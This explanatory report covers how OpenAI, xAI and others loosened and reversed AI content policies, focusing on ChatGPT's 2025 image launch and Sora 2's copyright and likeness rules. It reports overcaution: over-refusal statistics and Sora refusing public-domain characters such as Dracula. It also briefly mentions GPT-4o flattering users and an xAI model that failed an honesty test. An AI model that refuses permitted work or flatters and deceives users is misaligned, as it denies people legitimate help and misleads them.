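# Loosening and reversing AI content policies around major model launches

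## What a content policy is and how to tell when it has changed

An AI content policy is the set of rules, written or built into the product, on what a generative model may produce and for whom. The rules cover text, images, video and sound. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic set their own rules and often revise them when they release a new product. A loosening is a change that lets users obtain material the company's earlier products refused. A rollback is a full or partial reversal of a change after release. Some companies instead launch with strict rules and relax them later, or use a staged release, giving access to a few users first and widening it in steps.

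People disagree about whether companies loosen their rules at launch to win users. To settle this for any one product, an observer has to know whether a rule changed. This is hard because a company's published policy is only one of several things that determine what a user gets.

### One picture, many layers

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for a photorealistic picture of a serving prime minister eating an ice cream at a summit.

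The published usage policy applies first. It binds users, and OpenAI can close the account of anyone who breaks it, but the text itself doesn't block anything. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits impersonation, political campaigning, and using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clearly allows a cartoon of the prime minister and clearly rules out a fake press photograph of a bribe, while the ice cream example falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), a guidance page, clarifies some of this. Users may not edit a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent, but ChatGPT can often draw a public figure from a written description, and a public figure who objects can submit a form. That arrangement is an opt-out, meaning that the company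 allows the use unless the affected person or rights holder objects, whereas an opt-in would bar the use until they agreed.

Behind the usage policy stands the behaviour specification, a company's document on how its model should respond, including what it should refuse. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company cited the Model Spec in support of giving users as much creative freedom as its safety standards allow, which favours the ice cream. (A system card is the safety and test report a company publishes with a model.)

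Engineers then train the chat model to decline certain requests. In ChatGPT, the chat model receives the user's words before any image tool does, and after this training it may refuse without calling the tool. Refusing a harmless request is called an over-refusal.

Developers can also steer a trained model with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. Adding one line against depicting serving politicians could block the ice cream picture overnight, and deleting the line could allow it again. Such edits can have large effects. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tests how models handle requests for contentious speech, found in late 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 Fast fully complied with 77.5% of them. xAI then rewrote the system prompt to reduce refusals and asked for a retest, and the score rose to 94.1%. For the version of the model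 that answers without first reasoning at length, it rose from 77.9% to 97.9%.

Safety classifiers come next. These are separate models that screen requests or outputs and block or reroute those they flag. In the image system of March 2025, classifiers checked the prompt once the chat model had called the image tool, and another model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, inspected the finished picture. A request for a picture of the prime minister could therefore pass the chat model and the prompt check, and the picture could still be blocked after the system had made it. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* described the check before image generation as the work of safety classifiers. By September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described policy checks run by a language model. That may be a new mechanism or only new wording, and someone reading only the usage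 policy would not learn of either.

Finally, what a company allows can depend on the user. OpenAI places extra limits on users it believes are under 18. Anthropic does not offer its models in every country, and any company can reserve a tool for paying subscribers. Trusted access schemes give vetted users capabilities that are blocked for the public. Anthropic runs two, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Written policies and automated blocks also don't always match. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into one of its real-time blocks does not in itself mean that a user has broken the policy.

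The identity of the politician may matter too. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, warned that products built on many of the major language models could be inadvertently spreading limits on speech that may reflect particular governments' efforts to stifle political criticism. It added that users may not know how much models differ from one another or between jurisdictions. The choice of product matters as well. OpenAI answered the same request differently in its video app Sora, which blocked public figures unless they had entered their own likeness through a consent feature, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*.

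Any of these layers can change while the published policy stays the same. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw adult public figures, which it had tried to prevent in its earlier DALL·E models. It disclosed the change in the system card, but the changelog of its usage policies has no entry between 29 January and 29 October of that year.

OpenAI's tests from the same launch roughly show how much a single layer matters. The company took thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards and replayed them with and without the chat model's own refusals. With only the filters running, the system produced forbidden output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. With the chat model's refusals added, forbidden output fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Removing those refusals would therefore have cut wrongful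 refusals by more than half and increased forbidden output by about half, with no change to the written policy. On prompts modelled on everyday use, the difference in wrongful refusals was much smaller (0.4% against 0.7%), which suggests that people working near the edge of the rules would have noticed the change immediately but most others would not.

### Four changes that look alike

A drop in refusals looks the same to users whatever caused it. Four quite different events can cause such a drop, or a sudden run of shocking output.

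A company deliberately loosens its content policy when it decides to allow material it used to refuse. The best evidence of such a decision is the company's own statement. Sometimes a company also argues for the change in public, as Joanne Jang of OpenAI did for images in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

A fix for over-refusal leaves the rule unchanged and stops the model from declining requests the rule always allowed. Companies have an obvious reason to call a loosening a fix, so the label alone is weak evidence. A better test is whether the company's earlier rules or products permitted the material. The change to Grok 4 Fast passes this test based on xAI's earlier products. xAI's models typically scored above 90% on SpeechMap's prompts, so Grok 4 Fast's 77.5% looked like a fault, and the new system prompt returned the model to the company's normal level.

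When a company fails to enforce an unchanged rule, its product generates material that the company still forbids. Every system lets some of this material through. In September 2026, OpenAI tested its main image model with prompts written to draw out violations, and 1.09% of them resulted in a forbidden image being shown. These prompts were far harsher than ordinary traffic, so the figure does not estimate everyday failures, but when a product has hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny failure rate produces many screenshots. One appalling image is therefore weak evidence of a new rule. Cases are harder to classify when a company keeps the written rule but chooses to launch a product with weak filters. Whether that counts as loosening depends on what the company knew about the filters before launch, which outsiders seldom learn without leaked or court-ordered documents.

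Some changes in a model's behaviour fall under no content rule. A chat model may start to flatter its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, without writing anything that a usage policy bans. Filters for forbidden topics won't detect this change, and neither will a comparison of policy texts.

### How outsiders detect a change

The easiest way to tell whether a content policy has changed is to compare its old and new texts. Anthropic keeps superseded versions online, including its *Usage Policy* (2024), and its *Usage policy update* (2025) gave a month's notice of new terms. OpenAI links to its previous version and publishes a short changelog. Independent archives let readers compare versions without relying on the company. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025, which is too late to cover that year's big image and video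 launches. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built Transparency Hub, which collects company policies automatically and lets users compare versions (Harvard ASML, 2026). ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial tracker, has the widest coverage, listing 59 platforms and 9,467 provisions.

Automated comparison often flags changes that don't affect the policy. On 29 June 2026 the same tracker logged a modification to OpenAI's usage policies, but ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that OpenAI had only added a language menu. Reading two versions side by side is slower but more informative. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) saved on 3 October 2025 contains the same likeness clause, word for word, as the November 2026 version, although OpenAI released two new image systems in between. The clause on professional advice did change. In 2025 users could not use the service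 for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. By November 2026 the ban applied to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others, so on its face it no longer covers people asking on their own behalf. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not mention that edit, unless the phrase about clarifying "requirements for high-stakes uses" was meant to cover it.

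System card scores come closer to what users receive, because companies test the whole chain of safeguards. But OpenAI scores its image systems on whether the output violates its own policies. If the company decides that a kind of picture is now acceptable, that picture stops counting as unsafe, and the safety score can hold steady or improve while users can get pictures that were previously forbidden. Changes in the scores can also reflect very few pictures. Between the image systems of April and September 2026, the share of adversarial political prompts that ended in a forbidden picture fell from 1.06% to 0.35%. Those percentages fit a drop from three pictures to one in a set of 282 prompts, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences of this type were statistically significant.

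The most direct way to detect a policy change is to send the same prompts to the models repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman to do this for more than 400 social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that the system can detect changes in company policy that nobody announced. The team tested both OpenAI's stand-alone moderation filter and two of its chat models. This is a sensible design because a change that appears in only the filter or only the chat models points to the layer that changed.

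SpeechMap works on a larger scale. It asks models to write contentious material, such as a passionate speech in favour of permanently taking the vote away from felons, and a second model labels each answer complete, evasive or a denial. In its 2026 update, SpeechMap counted 569,000 responses from 269 models, of which 63.6% were complete, 28.3% were denials and 7.4% were evasive. It also gives each company an index, a six-month moving average weighted towards recent releases. The French company Mistral had just overtaken xAI at the top of the index because xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it did not.

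Changing the judge model can move these scores. When SpeechMap replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast, Anthropic's company score dropped from 42.9 to 39.3, though no Claude model had changed. About 5% of all labels changed, and on a trial sample most candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time. A shift of three or four points may therefore come from the judge alone, but the 16 to 20 points that Grok 4 Fast gained are well above the usual effect of changing judges.

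SpeechMap also covers only written speech, so it would not register the prime minister's ice cream. It queries models through the developer interface, not the apps most people use, and results can differ between the two. In an audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found ChatGPT's app safer than OpenAI's developer interface, but then discovered that the app was serving a different model, so it could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the model explained the gap.

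A policy change at a single launch is harder to interpret when the whole industry is moving in the same direction. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ran more than 500 prompts through the main chatbots and concluded that refusals of controversial content had declined since 2024. A company that loosens its policy in such a period may be following its competitors rather than seeking attention for its launch, although following competitors can also be commercially motivated.

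The Midas Project, a watchdog group, relies mostly on people rather than software to track changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them, which it records on its Watchtower dashboard. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts the group's findings from early 2026 into companies evading their rules, ignoring them and changing them. It lists xAI under "ignoring" because the company had pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test, then a week later released one that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. An automated text comparison would not have flagged the release, because the policy's wording had not changed. But Watchtower mainly follows safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will handle severe risks. Some of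 these contain a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its requirements if a rival releases a model without comparable safeguards. The dashboard gives much less attention to everyday rules on faces, nudity or copyrighted characters, so a launch that loosened only those rules might not be recorded.

### Questions to put to each case

Since no single method catches everything, launches are easiest to compare when the same six questions are put to each.

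A policy change can be described by what changed and in which layer, how close to launch it happened, and whom it affected. A new clause in the usage policy and a new line in a system prompt may have the same effect on users, but only the first leaves a public record. A rule that a company relaxes on release day may have a different explanation from one it relaxes after six months of complaints about over-refusal. Users usually benefit from a loosening, but the people it harms are often others, such as the person in the picture, the owner of a character, or a child.

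If the company reversed the change, what triggered the reversal? The trigger may be public anger, a regulator's letter, a threatened lawsuit or the company's own monitoring, and more than one may occur in the same week. How many days did the reversal take? The count should run from public release to the first restriction that users actually met, because companies often promise a fix before they deliver it. How much did the company reverse? It may withdraw the feature, block one kind of request, or keep everything and charge for it. For products that launched with strict policies and loosened them later, the same three questions apply to the loosening.

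The evidence varies in quality. A claim in a lawsuit is an allegation until a court or a document confirms it. A company's account of its motives is its own explanation, which may be true. A dated policy text or a repeatable test can show that something changed and when, but evidence of why usually has to come from internal messages or sworn testimony.

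## ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI launched a new image generator in ChatGPT and relaxed several of its rules on images. Two days later Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, defended the changes in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called the launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom". OpenAI was therefore promoting the looser rules as part of the product, although that alone does not prove it loosened them to attract users.

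### The rules before and after

ChatGPT previously generated images with DALL·E 3, a separate model. In the launch's system card, OpenAI compared some of its new rules with those for DALL·E, and Jang gave examples of requests that ChatGPT used to refuse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* listed hateful symbols among the images OpenAI had previously banned. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that the older models had refused to imitate the styles of either living artists or studios.

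| Kind of picture | Before | From 25 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Filters aimed to stop every picture of them | ChatGPT can draw them from a written description unless they opt out |
| Hateful symbols | ChatGPT refused | ChatGPT can draw them in critical, educational or neutral settings, but not in praise of extremism |
| Racial and physical features | ChatGPT refused some edits, without a clear guideline | ChatGPT can make such edits |
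| Violence | Stricter on borderline cases | Generally acceptable in art and fiction, with limits on photorealistic gore |
| Art styles | Refusals for living artists and for studios | Refusals for living artists only |
| Minors | Protections against sexual abuse imagery | Stronger protections, no edits to photographs of children, no photorealistic pictures of famous minors |
| Erotic content | Off limits | Still off limits, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes |

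The rule on public figures is the clearest loosening. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison called it "much more permissive than for DALL-E" in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. He also noticed that OpenAI was releasing the generator gradually, starting with paying customers, while everyone else still got DALL·E pictures with no indication of which model they were using. Screenshots from the first few days are therefore poor evidence of what either set of rules allowed.

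The change on physical features looks more like a fix for over-refusal. By Jang's account, nobody at OpenAI had decided that "make this person heavier" was an offensive request. The model refused it without a guideline, and the refusal implied that being heavy was shameful.

OpenAI was strict about editing photographs of children. It built a classifier to sort uploaded pictures into photographs of adults, photographs of children and everything else, and ChatGPT would not edit those labelled as children. In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photographs of children but only 78% of the photographs of adults. One in five of the pictures it labelled as a child was not a photograph of a child. OpenAI had tuned it to err towards labelling pictures as children. It also designed the classifier to give that label to any photograph showing both an adult and a child,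 so ChatGPT would not edit most family snapshots. OpenAI was evidently still willing to refuse many harmless requests where it thought the harm serious enough.

### Jang's case against blanket refusals

Jang argued that cautious companies tend to overlook what their restrictions prevent. Broad restrictions feel safe to the people who write them because they can easily picture the harm, whereas nobody sees the jokes, lessons and ideas lost to refusals. She described OpenAI staff asking themselves whether better memes were really necessary when people could use the same memes to hurt someone. She thought this was the wrong question because it requires staff to justify every small, everyday benefit against a hypothetical worst case. She also thought that AI company employees were badly placed to decide what other people should create, and that each launch had shown them uses they had not imagined.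 In her view, they should therefore ask whether a picture could cause real-world harm or merely made them uncomfortable. A ban on swastikas, for example, blocks their use in history lessons as well as on recruitment posters.

Willison also found this persuasive because he remembered when OpenAI had the only models worth using. In a note on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, he wrote that its refusals at the time seemed to push San Francisco's cultural values onto the whole world.

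The argument depends on being able to distinguish a picture meant for a lesson from one meant for a poster. Jang gave "more precise technical levers" as one reason for the more permissive policy, and the system card allows a partial check of that precision. OpenAI banned nearly all erotic pictures, while its rules on violent, abusive and hateful pictures depended on context. In OpenAI's replays of outside testers' conversations, the full system produced forbidden output in 2.1% of the erotic cases and wrongly refused 11.6% of permitted requests. For violent, abusive and hateful pictures, the figures were 4.8% and 20.5%. The comparison is rough because the testers wrote different prompts for each category, but the system had higher rates of both errors where the rules depended on context, as one would expect if such rules are harder to enforce than flat bans. On prompts modelled on everyday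 use, which OpenAI chose from across the risk categories, 6.8% of outputs broke its rules even with every safeguard running.

There was little evidence that the old rules had caused too many refusals. In February 2025 Jang had asked users on X whether ChatGPT had ever refused them "for no good reason", according to *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025). This was a sensible way to collect complaints but not to measure how common they were. Her post a month later gave two examples of needless refusals and no counts. OpenAI published wrongful refusal rates for the new generator but none for DALL·E 3, though the same document compared the two models in detail on demographic bias. Without the old rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much the new policy reduced over-refusal.

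OpenAI offered no estimate of the added harm either. Jang presented her view that the benefits were larger as a judgement, and she may well have been right. She expected OpenAI to revise the policy as it learned from use.

### Who has to object

Jang did not want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection from being drawn. Her solution was an opt-out list open to anyone the models could depict. This moves the work from the company to the person in the picture, though it sounds neutral. The DALL·E rules protected an actor without her having to do anything, but now anyone can use the tool to draw her until she learns that it exists, finds the form and submits it. She then has to do the same at every other company with a similar rule.

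Willison wondered on launch day whether public figures would rush to opt out. By 10 April, UTS had described a flood of pictures of public figures and said that Australian politicians had either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could. BGR, a technology site, objected on 28 March to how easily ChatGPT could now make deepfakes, and cited the actor Scarlett Johansson's recent complaint about a deepfake video attacking Kanye West.

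The opt-out list also fits poorly with OpenAI's own reasons for the change. The company wanted to make room for satire and political speech, but a politician who opts out blocks fair cartoons of himself as well as fake photographs of his arrest. The people with the most to gain from suppressing satire are also the most likely to have staff who can fill in the form. OpenAI also still had to decide who counts as a public figure, because it had to identify the famous minors whose photorealistic pictures it blocked. A rule against deceptive pictures, such as the likeness clause in OpenAI's usage policy, avoids some of these problems but is much harder to automate than a list of names.

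### What drew the users

The image generator became very popular within hours of its release, according to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*. People uploaded photographs of themselves and asked ChatGPT to redraw them in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Altman joined in by changing his profile picture on X. The best-known figure from those weeks is a claim, which UTS repeated with some caution, that one million people signed up to ChatGPT in a single hour. That figure is a peak and doesn't show how many of them stayed.

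On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported a total of more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the company's developer interface. By 4 November, the weekly total had reached 4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which explicitly included the company's coding product, Codex, in the count.

The looser rules could explain part of the first rush. If UTS was right that older models refused studio styles, the Ghibli craze depended on a change to that rule. But it also depended on a model that could redraw a photograph, which OpenAI listed among the abilities DALL·E had lacked. The other loosenings had little to do with it, since people turning holiday photographs into cartoons didn't need to draw senators or swastikas. Users who mainly wanted fewer rules could already go to xAI's Grok, which had few guardrails on fake pictures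 of politicians, according to CTV News' *Elon Musk's AI photo tool is generating realistic, fake images*.

Better technology does not explain everything either. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy* points out that Google had released a public prototype of conversational image editing earlier the same month. OpenAI may have benefited from higher quality, ChatGPT's existing audience, the Ghibli style or all three, and its published figures don't separate these effects. The growth in autumn 2026 is easier to interpret, because the number of pictures rose by up to a third in eight weeks in which OpenAI announced no loosening and introduced one new restriction. Faster and better models, or more users, can evidently increase use without looser rules.

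The same distinction applies to the harms. The Decoder, a German technology site, reported that the new generator made it much easier to forge documents. That came from the improvement in quality, since a forged receipt needs legible text and realistic paper, not a celebrity or a hateful symbol. Celebrity deepfakes depended on both the better model and the new rule.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that Jang's account of OpenAI's motives was incomplete. It pointed to competition from xAI and political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". This is plausible, and the timing fits, but the article cited no internal evidence. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since a generator that could edit photographs needed new rules on photographs by launch day, whatever OpenAI thought about free expression.

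### What OpenAI tightened afterwards

Most of the loosening lasted, and the supposed reversal that attracted the most attention never happened. A few days after launch, eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reported that OpenAI had added a refusal for the styles of living artists. But that refusal was in the system card from the first day, and eWeek noted that the same words had appeared in DALL·E 3's card in 2023. ChatGPT did turn down some Ghibli requests on copyright grounds. According to The Decoder, this appeared to conflict with the behaviour OpenAI intended, since the company blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles. That distinction was always thin, because users who could not ask for the style of Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed its most famous films, could ask for the studio's style instead.

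OpenAI kept the general approach in its next generator, GPT Image 1.5, in December 2025. Its filters still covered sexual and violent pictures, but *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy* warned that people could still use the generator to make embarrassing pictures of others without their consent. OpenAI was more careful with video, restricting uploads that showed photorealistic people when it launched Sora 2 that autumn.

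OpenAI introduced a new restriction with Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. It had asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and then had a bioweapons expert check them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a few were accurate enough to be potentially helpful. In response, the company wrote a biological safety policy specifically for images and applied it to all user inputs and all of the generator's outputs.

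The same system card shows the generator moving away from outright refusal. Images 2.0 has a mode that reasons before drawing, which OpenAI trained to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. Before filtering, the ordinary mode drew a forbidden picture for 22% of prompts written to provoke violations, and the reasoning mode for 6.7%. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.1% and 99.2%. This approach is arguably closer to what Jang wanted than anything available at her launch, although a user given a harmless substitute may not realise the model has declined part of the request.

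OpenAI used a similar method for its clearest restriction on political pictures, which came almost nineteen months after the original launch. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, it began responding with cartoons to requests for pictures that showed election interference or might discourage people from voting. Users can still get a cartoon of a stuffed ballot box, but should not be able to get a convincing photograph of one. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to reduce the risk of people mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while leaving room for illustration and commentary. It cites the approaching vote but no particular incident.

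OpenAI also made its pictures easier to trace. In March 2025 it attached metadata recording where a picture came from, though The Decoder warned that knowledgeable users might strip it out. In 2026 OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that can survive a screenshot, and previewed a public tool for checking pictures.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI released its current image model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. The company has not reinstated DALL·E's ban on drawing any public figure, and it still offers the opt-out form. *OpenAI Beefs Up ChatGPT's Image Generation Model* reports that a reviewer got photorealistic pictures of a film star from Images 2.0 when it came out in April. The usage policy's likeness clause still prohibits deceptive pictures, and in September OpenAI stated that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people, places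 or events violate its policies.

As in March 2025, OpenAI bans nearly all erotic images, while its rules on hateful material depend on what the image shows. In September's tests of Images 2.5, which again used prompts written to provoke violations, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 11.9% of the hate prompts. The hate figure was low because the model drew something acceptable for 87.7% of those prompts.

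Satire may be one area where OpenAI has become stricter. In March 2025, it gave satirical speech as a reason for allowing images of public figures. In a note to the September 2026 results, it listed religious figures and religious satire among the categories "that should be protected against", alongside compromising depictions of real people. The note describes test prompts and does not state the rule, so ChatGPT may still produce plenty of religious satire. Jang's test asked staff to separate real-world harm from their own discomfort. Religious satire is hard to place under that test, and OpenAI did not explain which of the two it had in mind.

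## Sora 2, from opt-out to opt-in

On 30 September 2025, six months after relaxing its image rules, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates short videos with sound. It also launched an app, Sora, in which people could make ten-second clips and scroll through a feed of other people's. Users could put SpongeBob SquarePants or Pikachu in a clip unless the character's owner had objected. Three days later, Sam Altman announced that owners would decide how people could use their characters. By 20 October, complaints had also led OpenAI to stop videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and to strengthen its protection of living actors.

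### Characters, the living and the dead

OpenAI had separate rules for copyrighted characters, living people and dead public figures. It reversed only the rule on characters.

| | At launch | By late October 2025 | What stayed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Available unless the owner opted out | Blocks on well-known characters, with owners setting the terms | Characters whose owners agree |
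| Living people | Barred unless the person opted in | Same rule, stronger enforcement | People who have opted in |
| Dead public figures | Available | Available unless the estate objects, with King blocked | Most historical figures |

At launch, Sora 2's opt-out rule left most of the work of protecting characters to their owners. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* that OpenAI would not accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's work. Studios had to make requests one at a time, which no company was equipped to do, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Disney wrote to OpenAI that it did not have to opt out to keep its rights under copyright law, and told the company to exclude all Disney material.

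On 3 October, Altman's *Sora update #1* promised rights holders control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls", including the power to forbid any use of a character. He also planned to share revenue with those who agreed to let their characters be used. He gave no date beyond "soon", and warned that some videos that should be blocked would get through. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, was not satisfied. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), published on 6 October, its chairman, Charles Rivkin, put "soon" in quotation marks and insisted that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement.

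The new arrangement may not have been a full opt-in. Lee and Masunaga report in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights* that OpenAI described guardrails against "well-known characters", reviewers who removed offending videos and a way for owners to request removal. These measures protected a famous character like SpongeBob better than the hero of a self-published comic, whose creator might still have had to find the video and ask for its removal.

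From the first day, at least on paper, Sora 2 could show living people only if they had opted in. They did this through a feature called "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed "characters". Users captured their own face and voice, chose who could put them in videos, and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video they appeared in, including other people's drafts. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI said it also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not signed up. Renbarger, Dotan and Weber tested the app in its first days for *OpenAI's Sora 2 Heralds the AI Era for Social Media* (2025) and found that it refused to show celebrities who had no account linked to their likeness.

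Users still generated videos of some celebrities, including Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, whose voice and face they used without his consent. Cranston alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI, two big talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduced. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and strengthened its guardrails. It also agreed to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

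MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* presented the opt-in for performers as a new policy. But the joint statement, which the union and agencies signed after attacking the company for weeks, described it as OpenAI's policy "from the start". Together with the launch rules and the early test, this suggests that OpenAI failed to enforce an existing rule in the Cranston episode. It is less clear what OpenAI had told the agencies before launch.

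The launch rules did not mention dead public figures. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. rewriting his "I Have a Dream" speech, Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets, and the children's television host Fred Rogers welcoming the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. Zelda Williams begged people to stop sending her videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams. On 16 October OpenAI paused depictions of King after his daughter Bernice objected. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes OpenAI's joint statement with the King estate, which accepts in principle that public figures and their families should have the final say over the use of a likeness. But the statement also cited free speech interests in depicting historical figures and left estates to ask for removal, so the rule was still an opt-out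 for everyone except King.

OpenAI did not explain who counted as a historical figure or whether each family would have to apply separately. Bernice King rejected the free speech argument for many of the videos of her father, calling them "foolishness". Fortune (2025) reported that by 11 November OpenAI had also cracked down on videos of Jackson and Rogers doing outlandish things, but only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union. This kind of opt-out works for estates with lawyers and a famous name to protect, but someone who died without either may have nobody to make the request.

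When OpenAI began blocking copyrighted characters, users could still generate videos of historical figures. Some users posted videos protesting the blocks, including one in which an AI-generated Martin Luther King Jr. called for an end to them.

### How much Sora grew before each restriction

Sora was available only by invitation, only on iPhones, and only in the United States and Canada when most of these rules changed.

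| Date | OpenAI's rules | Sora's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Week before release | OpenAI tells studios and agencies about the opt-out for characters | App not yet available |
| 30 September 2025 | Release, with characters available unless owners object | About 110,000 installs on the first day |
| 3 October | Altman announces the reversal, and users start to run into blocks | No. 1 in the App Store |
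| 6 October | Motion Picture Association demands immediate action | Past 1 million downloads |
| 16 and 20 October | Pause on King, then the joint statement with Cranston | Still No. 1 a few weeks after launch |
| November | October's restrictions still in place | About 3.3 million downloads in the month |
| January 2026 | October's restrictions still in place | 1.2 million downloads, No. 101 in the US App Store |
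| 23 March 2026 | OpenAI lets users make videos from photographs of other people | 4.7 million monthly users |

Reports of Sora's first-week downloads differ. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced on 9 October that the app had passed a million downloads in under five days. BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025) compared this with a tracking estimate of 627,000 in seven days, slightly more than ChatGPT's app had in its first week. The analytics firm Appfigures later raised its first-day estimate from 56,000 to 110,000, and Digital Watch's *Appfigures revises iOS estimates as Sora’s launch on Android launch leaps ahead* put the first week above a million, so Peebles' figure looks about right.

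If so, Sora reached a million downloads within two days of Altman's post. According to 9to5Mac, the app was already at the top of the App Store by the day he published the post. Most of those million downloads probably came while the opt-out for characters was in force, and all of them came before OpenAI restricted depictions of King or strengthened its protection of actors.

Copyrighted characters may not have been what made Sora popular. Much of what Renbarger and colleagues saw in their feed was Altman in increasingly surreal scenes, which the consent rules allowed. The app also stayed popular after the restrictions. Sherwood News reported that it was still at the top of the App Store a few weeks after launch, and Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates about 3.3 million downloads in November. The November figure is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI had by then released Sora on Android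 and stopped requiring invitations in its main markets. An estimated 470,000 people installed the Android version on its first day.

Downloads fell by 32% in December and by another 45% in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. If losing SpongeBob had put off new users, the drop should have come sooner. Daily users, however, peaked at around a million shortly after launch and soon fell to less than half that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Stricter rules could have caused some of that early loss, but so could fading novelty, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. On the day of the reversal, Renbarger and colleagues had warned that Sora's appeal might not last, comparing it with Can of Soup, an earlier app for making playful AI portraits of friends, whose users had quickly lost interest.

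### Complaints about the new blocks

Eight days after launch, users were complaining that Sora refused almost everything. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported refusals for characters in the public domain, including Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When the site's reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app responded that the content might be too similar to "third-party content", although Dracula comes from an 1897 novel and can be used without permission. The next day, Peebles effectively conceded the problem by promising "fixes to overmoderation".

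The same filters also let protected material through. After the new blocks arrived, TheWrap's reporter quickly generated a dancing Godzilla and a flight through a *Star Wars* trench, chased by TIE fighters. Warner Bros. Discovery complained to OpenAI about characters from *Rick and Morty*. Both kinds of error are to be expected when a company has to extend its filters within days, without a list of what each owner would allow. A system designed around an opt-in would have needed such a list, or at least a working block, before release.

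### Learning from use, or asking forgiveness

Altman attributed the change to what OpenAI had learned from the launch. He wrote in his post that the company had discussed the question at length beforehand, but could "do more than just theorize" once the product was out. A few days later he added that video had "felt more different to images than people expected", according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he rejected the suggestion that the episode vindicated moving fast and breaking things. He said OpenAI had talked to many rights holders first, and most of those he had spoken to wanted their characters in Sora, with more restrictions than they would need for still pictures. He admitted this was a biased sample.

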